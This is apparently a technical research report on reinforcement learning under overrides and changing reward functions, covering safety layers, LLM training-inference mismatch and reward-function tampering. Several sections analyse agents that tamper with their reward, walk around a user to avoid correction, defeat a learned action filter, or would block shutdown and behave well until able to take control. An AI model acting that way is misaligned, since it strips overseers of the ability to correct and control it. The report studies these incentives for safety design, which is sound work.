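They also conjecture that learning does not converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent, and a win gives 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The policies kept swinging between moves in five runs of a softmax learner and five runs of a learner that was greedy except when exploring. The returns in this table follow from each problem's reward rules.

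| Problem | Best policy | Return | Only ratifiable policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one box | 10 | Always both boxes | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Asymmetric version | Aleppo two thirds of the time | 6.7 | The same | 6.7 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | Always the same move | 0 | Each move a third of the time | −3 |

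The last row is the worst case for a value-based learner. The opponent copies the agent's probabilities, so wins and losses are equally likely, and the average return is −9 times the chance of a win. Always playing rock produces only draws. An even mix, the only policy the learner could converge to, makes wins and losses as common as possible and therefore has the lowest average return.

The share of time that the agent spends on each action might settle down even if the policy keeps changing. For one-state problems and learners that become nearly deterministic, Bell and colleagues prove that if the shares settle, all actions with a positive long-run share must earn the same reward when the agent plays them exclusively. The three moves in rock-paper-scissors meet this condition because each earns 0, but in the experiments their shares kept oscillating with longer and longer periods.

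### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of dependence in systems that their designers retrain again and again, such as recommender systems whose users change in response. Write $M(\pi)$ for the environment after it has adapted to policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi', M(\pi))$ for the expected return of $\pi'$ in that environment. A performatively optimal policy maximizes $V(\pi, M(\pi))$. A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ satisfies

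$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', M(\pi_S)),$$

so it is optimal in the environment that it brings about. Apart from states that the agent never reaches, this is the same condition as ratifiability. Mandal and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Bell and colleagues, whose model in their view leads to no notion of equilibrium, but a ratifiable policy is an equilibrium.

An example with one state and two actions shows the difference between stable and optimal policies. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, action $a$ gives a reward of $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and action $b$ gives $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$, where $\epsilon$ is small and positive. Action $b$ is better whenever $\theta$ is positive, so the only stable policy always chooses $b$ and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. A policy earns $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta(1-2\theta)$ per step on average, which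 is highest at $\theta = \tfrac14$. The optimal policy therefore takes the worse action a quarter of the time, because this raises the reward for the better one.

Mandal and colleagues look for stable policies by retraining. The designer deploys a policy, waits for the environment to adapt, computes the best policy for the adapted environment, and repeats. To make this converge, they subtract a penalty from the reward, $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared discounted visits to each state–action pair. They prove convergence to a stable policy for the penalized problem if

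$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ measure how strongly the rewards and transition probabilities react to the policy.

This condition requires a very large $\lambda$. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, $\epsilon_r = 0.01$ and no change in the transitions, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 75,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total return is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments used much smaller penalties. In the experiments, a learner steered an actor through a gridworld. Other agents could override the actor's moves, and they adapted to the learner's policy. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to converge when the other agents reacted sharply to small changes in the policy. When they reacted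 more smoothly, it converged once $\lambda$ was large enough.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how much less reward a stable policy earns than the optimal one, and this bound shrinks to zero as the environment's reaction gets weaker. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result from tabular to linear MDPs and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies in that setting.

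When the reaction is strong, an algorithm has to aim at the optimal policy directly. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how the return changes with the policy by comparing nearby policies, each in the environment it produces. Black-box search compares policies the same way, whereas retraining evaluates each new policy in the environment produced by the old one. They prove that their algorithm reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time, but for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. The proof requires the bonus to be strong relative to the environment's reaction, and the reaction to be smooth.

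If the reaction is not smooth, there may be no stable policy. Mandal (2026) therefore considers mixtures in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In a mixture, the designer draws a policy at random for each episode and the environment reacts to the one drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average across the environments the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that concerns only small changes to the policy. Mandal proves that a learner can get arbitrarily close to local stability however the environment reacts, but that in some environments mixtures cannot get arbitrarily close to global stability.

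The simplest version of the counterexample has two steps and two actions. The environment makes one action safe at both steps and the other fatal, choosing whichever assignment gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival. A mixture of two policies that choose almost evenly, one leaning slightly towards each action, faces each assignment half the time and survives about a quarter of the time. As with the separate decision-makers in Empirical Sarsa, no change at a single step improves this, but changing both steps together does. Always choosing action 1 at both steps raises the chance of survival to a half, because the agent then survives every episode in which action 1 is safe.

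A learner can come close to global stability if all the transition probabilities the environment can produce lie within a narrow range. Mandal describes the remaining gap as unavoidable, but the lower bound behind this claim applies only to learners with a limited number of trajectories.

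## Policy gradients and the choice of which action to record

Chen and Huang estimate how the return changes with the policy by deploying many slightly different policies, which takes a lot of data. Policy-gradient methods get a similar estimate from the actions in ordinary episodes, and much of the reinforcement learning for robots and language models relies on them. How these methods respond to an override depends on whether the training data records the action the policy proposed or the one the agent executed. Leike and colleagues instead grouped them with Sarsa, as algorithms that an interruption will normally influence.

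### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. It has no table of action values. After an episode, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The gradient on the right, called the score, points in the direction that makes action $A_t$ more likely. A high return $G_t$ moves the policy far in that direction. The designer subtracts a baseline $b$, often an estimate of the average return, from $G_t$ to make the updates less noisy.

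Suppose the policy's parameters are logits $\theta_k$, one per action, and it chooses action $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$. The score for logit $k$ is $1-\pi_k$ if the agent took action $k$, and $-\pi_k$ otherwise. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, taking the first gives scores of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

In an ordinary MDP the agent takes action $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, so the score averages $\pi_k(1-\pi_k) - (1-\pi_k)\pi_k = 0$. The baseline multiplies the score, so it adds zero on average, and the expected update remains the gradient of the expected return.

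Now let an override change the actions, and let the learner record what the agent executed. The agent executes action $k$ with probability $\dot\pi_k$, but the score still comes from $\pi$. Its average is

$$\dot\pi_k(1-\pi_k) - (1-\dot\pi_k)\,\pi_k = \dot\pi_k - \pi_k,$$

which is zero only if the override leaves the probabilities alone. In a problem with a single step, where action $k$ has reward $r_k$ and the average reward received is $\bar r$, the expected change to logit $k$ is proportional to

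$$\dot\pi_k\,(r_k - b) - \pi_k\,(\bar r - b).$$

In general this is not the gradient of the return, and the baseline no longer cancels. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the update, even though it can't change the best policy in a one-step problem.

In the watched corridor with three actions, Forward is worth 10, but the supervisor changes it to Stop half the time. Creep is worth 9.5, and the supervisor never changes it. Without a baseline, REINFORCE learns Creep, which is the best policy, but only because Stop has a reward of 0, so the steps credited to the wrong action add nothing to the update. With the average reward as the baseline, the result depends on where learning starts. Once the robot no longer chooses Stop, it learns Forward if it already chooses Forward more than about 63% of the time, and Creep otherwise.

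### The inverting bandit

Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one experiment, in an appendix. The environment has one state and three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and every episode lasts one step. The override inverts the policy's preferences by executing action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$. If the policy always chooses action 1, the agent executes it only 2.4% of the time and each of the others 48.8% of the time.

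They trained each algorithm 100 times. These are the average probabilities in the final policies, with the expected reward under the override:

| Algorithm | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
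| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The three table-based learners agree because they differ only in how they handle the next action, and a one-step episode has no next action. Each records the executed action, learns the correct rewards and picks the action with the highest reward. The evolution strategy learns to select the worst action because doing so is a good way to get the best one executed. REINFORCE performs worst. Langlois and Everitt write that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from the other algorithms, and they leave a precise characterization to future work.

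The formula for the expected update gives part of that characterization. Without a baseline, the logit of action 1 always rises relative to that of action 3, and once the probability of action 3 is close to zero, it also rises relative to that of action 2. The policy drifts towards action 1, as the table-based learners do, and its expected reward approaches −0.46.

With the average reward as the baseline, the expected change to logit $k$ is $\dot\pi_k(r_k - \bar r)$. In this bandit, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the probability $\pi_k$ is

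$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \pi_k} = -3\,\dot\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r).$$

The update therefore moves each logit in the direction that lowers the expected reward, so with small steps the expected reward falls throughout training. The probability of action 3 again goes to zero, but this time the probabilities of actions 1 and 2 settle at about 0.67 and 0.33, where $2e^{-3\pi_1} + 2e^{-3} = e^{-3\pi_2}$. The expected reward there is −0.58, the lowest of any policy. The best policy swaps the probabilities of actions 1 and 3, giving 0.33 to action 2 and 0.67 to action 3, and the evolution strategy came close to it.

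Neither calculation matches the reported 0.51, 0.49 and 0. No other constant baseline would match them either, because balancing the first two actions at those probabilities takes a baseline of about −5.5, which would make the probability of action 3 grow instead of shrinking to 0. But the table reports means over 100 runs, and a mean can describe a policy that no run learned. Some runs may have ended near action 1 and others near action 2, or training may have stopped before the policies settled. The reported reward of −0.54 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a single policy with exactly the average probabilities would also earn it. The experiment is good evidence that REINFORCE behaves differently from the other four algorithms, but it is weak evidence about which policy REINFORCE eventually learns.

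### Three ways to get a gradient back

A designer can repair the update by recording the proposed action, as in the whisky example. If the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, doing so makes the override part of the environment, and REINFORCE follows the gradient of the return the agent actually receives. It then has the same objective and the same two adversarial incentives as black-box search, though it can get stuck at a local optimum.

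This fails when the override depends on the policy in some other way. In the inverting bandit, an agent that drew a proposal from its policy and recorded it would learn nothing on average, because the override doesn't depend on the proposal. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's simulated action affects the real reward but isn't in the ordinary record of the episode, so REINFORCE would give the agent no incentive to behave well in the simulation for the sake of the real task. Adding the simulated action and its score to the record would restore the missing part of the gradient, and with it the incentive to fool the supervisor.

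The second repair keeps the executed action but computes its score under the empirical policy, $\nabla_\theta \log \dot\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$. This gives the true gradient for any override that the learner can express explicitly and differentiate. The common case is action masking, which builds the hard constraint described earlier into the policy, so that the proposed and executed actions are the same.

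The third option is to record the executed action and multiply the update by the importance weight $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)/\dot\pi(A_t \mid S_t)$. Actions that the override makes rarer count for more, so the weighted score averages to zero again and the baseline adds no bias. In the watched corridor, a robot that always chooses Forward executes it half the time. Those steps get a weight of 2 and the stopped ones a weight of 0, so the weighted average reward is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 10 = 10$, as if nobody had intervened.

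Which overrides the agent ignores depends on which actions the learner weights. If the learner weights only the present action, the return that follows still includes the effects of every later override, as in the objective of Empirical Sarsa. If it also multiplies in the weights of all later actions, it removes the effects of those overrides too, and the objective becomes that of Q-learning. For the corridor with Creep, the table shows the policies that the expected updates favour rather than the policies that learning converges to, because the convergence theorem for table-based learners doesn't cover policy gradients.

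| Recorded action | Importance weight | Corridor policy | Response to the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | None | Enter, then Creep | Adapts at every step |
| Executed | None | Depends on baseline and start | No consistent objective |
| Executed | Present action only | Press the button | Adapts to later overrides, ignores the present one |
| Executed | Present and all later actions | Enter, then Forward | Ignores it |

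The weights have two practical drawbacks. They can be large. In the inverting bandit, if the policy always chooses action 1, that action gets a weight of 41 on the rare occasions when the agent executes it. The weights also require the probability $\dot\pi$ of the executed action, which a program can report but a human who takes over the controls can't. Q-learning doesn't need this probability to ignore overrides.

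### What safety layers record

Engineers make this choice whenever they put a safety layer between a policy and a robot. The layer is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish four kinds of training record. The learner can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or the executed action. It can also store two records for each unsafe proposal, one with the proposed action and the penalty and one with the executed action. In every case the reward and the next state come from the executed action.

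One survey covers 17 general-purpose methods that replace an unsafe action or move it to the nearest safe one. Five of them store the proposed action, six add a penalty and two store the executed action. The other four have a special algorithm, intervene only after training or do not state their choice.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on a simulated quadrotor that has to hover in place. The algorithms included PPO, a widely used on-policy descendant of REINFORCE, and three off-policy methods: DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and TD3 and SAC, which train a policy using learned action values. The researchers trained each combination ten times. The table shows the results when the safety layer replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The first number is the mean reward after training (higher is better), and the second is the share of steps on which the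 layer intervened.

| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
| TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |
| DQN | −0.05, 0% | −0.06, 0% | −0.07, 1% | −0.07, 0% |

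Recording the executed action ruins PPO's performance and hardly affects the other algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to PPO's assumption that its data come from its current policy. In the discrete case, the formula for REINFORCE may help explain the failure. The agent never executes a forbidden action, so $\dot\pi_k = 0$, and the expected change to that action's logit is $-\pi_k(\bar r - b)$. PPO subtracts an estimate of the average return, which makes this change close to zero. The policy therefore gets little training signal to stop proposing forbidden actions, so it is roughly as expected that the layer corrects it on 82% of its steps. The formula omits other components of PPO, so this is at best part of the explanation.

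When the safety layer projected unsafe actions onto the nearest safe one, storing the executed action helped on average across all five algorithms, but it didn't help PPO. With continuous actions and projection, PPO scored −0.44 with executed actions and −0.31 with proposed ones. On a simpler pendulum task, the scores were −1.14 and −0.06. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy methods.

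The penalty gives the agent an incentive not to trigger the safety layer. If the layer is based on a proof about the machine's physics, the agent can avoid the penalty only by proposing safe actions. If the layer is a human supervisor, or a filter trained to imitate one, the agent has other ways to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. A penalty for interventions would strengthen the incentive to do this, and would also give the agent a reason to avoid its supervisor.

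*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) covers only projection, and compares treating the safety layer as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. If the layer is part of the environment, the learner estimates values for proposed actions. If it is part of the policy, the learner estimates values for executed actions, and the policy's gradient has to pass through the projection.

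They show that the distinction can disappear for a stochastic policy. Projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set, so the score of the executed action generally has no usable formula. Gros and colleagues showed earlier that using the score of the proposed action instead gives an unbiased gradient. If the learner also estimates only state values, as the on-policy method A2C does, both treatments produce identical updates throughout training. In the experiments, A2C earned the same return either way. Both versions follow the gradient of the return with the safety layer in place, so both adapt to that layer.

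The two treatments differ for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action. Suppose the safe actions are the numbers up to 1. The layer projects proposals of 2 and 3 to 1, so both earn the same reward. A perfect value estimate for proposed actions is therefore flat above 1 and gives the policy no direction in which to improve. The gradient through the projection is also zero there, because changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the executed action at 1. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They argue that it does more harm when the layer is part of the policy, because the gradient then always vanishes, whereas an imperfect value estimate for proposed actions may still slope in the right direction.

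Their experiments support this. They trained TD3 seven times on each of four tasks. Treating the layer as part of the environment was clearly better on three of them, and the other treatment was slightly better on the pendulum. Several runs that passed the gradient through the projection failed to converge.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the executed action is 1, a proposal of 3 is penalized four times as heavily as a proposal of 2. The placement of the penalty affects what the agent has an incentive to avoid. If the penalty is part of the reward, it enters the value estimates, and the agent learns to avoid states where corrections are likely. If it is a separate term in the policy's training loss, it penalizes only the current proposal. With the better of two such remedies, passing the gradient through the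 projection did at least as well as the penalized alternative on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### Samplers and trainers in language-model training

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the text so far is the state. A program called the inference engine generates the responses because it is fast, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same parameters, because they use different low-level routines, add numbers in a different order and round differently. Data that look on-policy are therefore slightly off-policy. In MAMDP terms, the training engine holds the virtual policy and the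 inference engine executes the empirical policy.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines token by token and finds that the differences are sometimes large enough to change which token is most likely.

Besides rounding, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists top-p sampling, which rules out the least likely tokens, as a cause of mismatch. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the sampler drops the last, it draws the first with probability 0.67. If it still reports 0.6, the trainer uses the wrong probability. Reporting probabilities from the distribution actually sampled fixes this. Converting a response to text and back can also split it into different tokens, so the trainer scores tokens that the sampler never chose.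 Passing the original token IDs to the trainer prevents this. The sampler may also be running older weights than the trainer.

What remains after these fixes calls for an importance weight. Let $p$ be the probability that the trainer gave the sampled token under the weights that generated it, and $q$ the probability that the sampler gave it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* separates two ratios:

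$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token};\theta)}{p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p}{q}.$$

The first measures how far training has moved the policy since the model generated the response. The second corrects for the difference between the engines. A token with $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.01$ appears half as often as the trainer's policy would choose it, so it gets a weight of 2.

In 2025, Yao and colleagues introduced truncated importance sampling for this purpose, which caps the weight. The cap limits the noise from rare tokens but leaves some of the original error uncorrected. In the inverting bandit, an extreme case, REINFORCE with full weights learns action 1 whatever the baseline. With weights capped at 2 and the average reward as the baseline, it settles at action probabilities near 0.61, 0.39 and 0. The mismatch between two engines is normally far smaller than in the bandit, so the cap should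 matter less. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, how well a correction works depends on where the mismatch comes from. The part due to numerical differences stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to old model parameters changes with each update.

The ratio $p/q$ corrects for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for how likely the sampler was to produce that text. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, so small errors would compound quickly. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.01 give a weight of about 21,000. Algorithms therefore usually weight only the present action. Because the reward arrives after the sampler has finished the response, it includes the effects of the sampler's later deviations, and the objective resembles that of Empirical Sarsa. In principle,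 training can then push the model towards text where those deviations reduce the reward less.

The trainer's policy may also not be the right one to optimize. If users get their answers from the same inference engine, those answers come from the empirical policy and include the deviations that the weights remove. Estimating the gradient of that policy's return requires the score of $q$, which an engine built only to generate text doesn't compute.

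## Reward functions that change while the agent acts

In the problems so far, something changed the agent's actions while the reward function stayed fixed. But an agent that can reach the computer that calculates its reward, or influence the people who update the reward function, can affect how its later behaviour is scored. Q-learning learns as if nobody will override its actions, but it ignores changes to its reward function only if the designer also changes which rewards it learns from.

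### A reward function inside the environment

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add the reward function to the MDP as a variable. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function at step $t$, and $\Theta_*$ the one the designer intended. The agent observes the reward $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, but the designer cares about $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The next reward function depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the action, which allows for both the agent's influence and the user's updates.

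The user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one eventually, provided that certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. Reward-function tampering means influencing the implemented function by breaking one of these conditions, so not all influence on it is tampering. Whether an influence counts as tampering depends on these conditions and on which part of the world counts as the reward function, and an ordinary MDP specifies neither.

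The running example is a gridworld called rocks and diamonds, where the agent pushes objects into a goal area. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the reward for each rock and each diamond in that area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function has both signs reversed. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both parameters. The agent can also flip a parameter itself by stepping on a tile. It is meant to do neither this nor walk around the user to avoid the correction.

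The grid contains two rocks and one diamond. To compare objectives, we can reduce it to two choices and score only the final state. First the agent picks a route. It can tamper, which sets both parameters to +1, or avoid the user, or pass the user. Then it decides what to put in the goal area. The possible scores are:

| In the goal area | Initial function | Corrected function | Both parameters +1 |
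|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

### Three objectives

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward it observes. At step $k$, it looks for the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

The influence diagram for this objective has the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, so changing the reward function may be an instrumental goal. In the example, the agent tampers and then collects everything, for an observed reward of 3.

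*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this argument to agents that understand the world well. Because tampering could yield so much reward, the optimal policy would also prevent people from switching the agent off or undoing the change. The agent would then have reason to behave well until it could take control. This argument concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach. As the paper acknowledges, a simpler agent may merely associate high reward with doing what people want.

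A current-reward-function agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only the subscript of $\Theta$ has changed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own program. The agent can't influence $\Theta_k$, which is already fixed when the agent acts. But if the reward function changes later, the agent will choose its later actions by the new function, and the sum doesn't specify whether the agent should take this into account.

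A change-considering agent does take it into account. Its diagram has a separate decision-maker at each step, with its own reward function. The first decision-maker's rewards depend on $\Theta_1$, and the diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^{1},$$

where $R_3^{1}$ is the reward at step 3 as judged by the first decision-maker. The agent may therefore want to preserve its reward function, so that its later actions serve its present goal. In the example, it avoids the user and collects the rocks.

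A change-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep using its current reward function to choose actions. Its diagram has one decision-maker and no arrow from the changed reward function $\Theta_2$ to the action $A_2$, so no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any of the agent's rewards. The agent therefore has no instrumental goal to cause or prevent a change.

Here are the values each objective gives the three routes at the start, with the choice the agent would actually make afterwards:

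| Route | Actual next choice | Observed reward | Change-considering | Change-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass the user | One diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The change-ignoring agent expects to collect two rocks whichever route it takes, so it values the routes equally. In the gridworld, the user stands on the direct route, and any small penalty for a detour makes the agent prefer the direct route. The agent passes the user, receives the correction and collects the diamond.

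The observed-reward agent scores 3, the change-considering agent 2 and the change-ignoring agent 1 under the reward function each ends up serving. Under the intended function, they score −1, −2 and +1. The change-ignoring agent is the only one that does anything useful, although it scores lowest under the function it serves.

The change-ignoring agent's success depends on the layout. If the direct route bypassed the user, the agent would never receive the correction and would collect rocks. If the route crossed the diamond parameter's tile, the agent would flip the parameter by accident and then collect everything. The agent may also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and removing them after the correction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two current-reward-function agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from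 accidents or to let the user change it.

### Three assumptions

The claims about these agents rest on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams:

- The reward function is private, so it does not directly affect the state.
- It is state-based, so the reward for a step depends on the state and not on which reward function is then in force.
- It is uninformative, so observing it does not help the agent predict what will happen next.

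If all three conditions hold, the only instrumental goal a change-considering agent can have for the reward function is to preserve it. The result for change-ignoring agents needs only the first two conditions, because these agents plan as if their later actions won't depend on later reward functions.

Each assumption can fail in practice. Privacy fails if other agents cooperate only with a machine whose reward function favours cooperation, because changing the function would then affect what they do. A change-considering agent might also alter its reward function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction reveals something useful about the environment.

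### Hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents

The three objectives have close precursors in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model of changing goals, each action includes a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts that its modified self will act differently. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy.

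Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Submitting a certain command instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives a hedonistic agent a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest possible. They prove that such a replacement is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. A realistic agent declines, because its modified self would stop trying to win. An ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to keep playing well even if it changes its utility function.

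The 2016 paper recommends realistic agents and treats indifference as a flaw, because an indifferent agent may damage itself. In the 2021 paper, the same indifference is useful because it leaves the user free to make corrections. The papers differ because Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function, which they assume is right, whereas in the rocks and diamonds example it is wrong. They acknowledge that realistic agents will resist correction, and add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

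These results describe agents that plan with a known model of how their actions change their goals. They don't show which kind of agent a learning rule produces. The updates that Q-learning and Sarsa make to their tables don't count as self-modification in the 2016 model, because the whole learning process is a single policy that maps histories to actions.

### Which learning rule has which objective

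Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw on the results about interrupted and overridden actions to suggest that Q-learning may be naturally change-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa may be naturally change-considering. They offer no proof or experiment. The derivations below are this report's own and use their definitions to test the suggestion.

**Learning from observed rewards.** Suppose the agent can see the reward parameters, so its table has an entry for each combination of state, reward function and action. The next state and reward function depend only on the present ones and the action, so each pair of state and reward function can be treated as a single state in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the observed reward. Given enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values of this MDP, which are 3 for tampering, 2 for avoiding the user and 1 for passing the user, so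 it learns to tamper. Sarsa does too, if its policy becomes greedy in the limit.

Q-learning is indifferent to overrides because its target takes the maximum over next actions, but this doesn't make it indifferent to changes in the reward function. The target still includes whatever reward the implemented function returned, and the estimates for later states come from rewards returned after the change.

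Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They trained DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on a variant of rocks and diamonds in which the original reward function is correct, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Over ten runs, DDQN learned to exploit the switch, and its true performance suffered.

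If the learner can't see the reward parameters, Q-learning may miss the benefit of tampering. In the reduced example, all three routes then lead to the same table entries, so a one-step target gives them equal values. Black-box search would still find that tampering and then collecting everything earns the most reward. Hiding the parameters is weak protection, because Q-learning would detect the difference if its targets summed the rewards from several steps or if the state description revealed which route the agent had taken.

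**Recomputing the rewards.** Now suppose the learner stores only states and actions, and calculates the reward afresh at each update with its current reward function $\theta$. The rest of Q-learning's update stays the same. While $\theta$ stays fixed, the table converges to the solution of

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s';\theta) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')\big].$$

The reward in this equation comes from the present reward function, and the maximum is taken as if that function will also guide the next action. No term represents how the reward function changes, so the equation expresses the change-ignoring objective. Under this objective, every route in the example has a value of 2.

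Relabelling the rewards in this way requires a private, state-based reward function that the learner can run on old states. If it weren't private, the same action in the same state could have different effects under different reward functions, and the stored data would mix them. When the user changes the function, the learner has to recompute its table, and until then its outdated values still favour the old goal.

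**Two reward functions at once.** A change-considering learner needs to keep apart the reward function that judges the future and the one that will govern the agent's behaviour. Let $Q_\theta(s,\eta,a)$ be the value, judged by $\theta$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the reward function in force is $\eta$. The values satisfy

$$Q_\theta(s,\eta,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s',\eta'}\big[R(s';\theta) + \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',\eta',\pi(s',\eta'))\big],$$

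$$\pi(s',\eta') = \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\eta'}(s',\eta',a').$$

The agent's next action is the one with the highest value under $\eta'$, the new reward function, but the result is still evaluated with $\theta$, the initial one. After tampering, the agent would collect everything, because that scores 3 under the new function. It scores 1 under the initial function, so the value of tampering is 1. Avoiding the user has a value of 2, so the agent keeps its reward function.

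A table indexed by only one reward function can't represent this distinction. At the step after the change, its target would contain the value under the new function, which is 3, and the learner would again maximize observed reward. The second index makes the table larger. The two parameters in rocks and diamonds have four possible settings, so the learner needs values for 16 pairs of reward functions, while the change-ignoring learner needs values only for the current reward function.

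The suggestion about Q-learning is therefore right if the learner recomputes its rewards, and wrong if it learns from the rewards it observed. For Sarsa, the suggestion is partly right. Sarsa can take its next action from the policy that will be in effect, as the change-considering objective requires. But ordinary Sarsa has only one value for that action, so it still needs the second index.

When the number of steps is fixed, the two-index equations always have a solution, and a planner can find it by working backwards from the last step, as the pseudo-code that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give for the change-considering agent does. If there is no last step, the problem is like a game in which each reward function corresponds to a player and the players take turns controlling the agent. There may then be no solution in which every policy is deterministic, and a learner could keep switching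 between policies, as some learners did in environments that react to the policy.

### Planning for a correction

A relabelled Q-learning agent accepts a correction but never prepares for one or seeks one out. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe agents that do, such as the direct learning agent, which tries to maximize the intended reward and treats what the user does as evidence about it. In the reduced example, suppose this agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds. Without more evidence, every choice has an expected score of 0. If it passes the user and learns the answer, it can expect $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, so it goes to the user. The agent would gain nothing by changing the parameters itself, because the intended reward function would stay the same.

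The designer has to specify how the user's behaviour depends on the intended reward function. The agent can't learn this from data, since it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also overvalue information and, for instance, interrogate the user by force.

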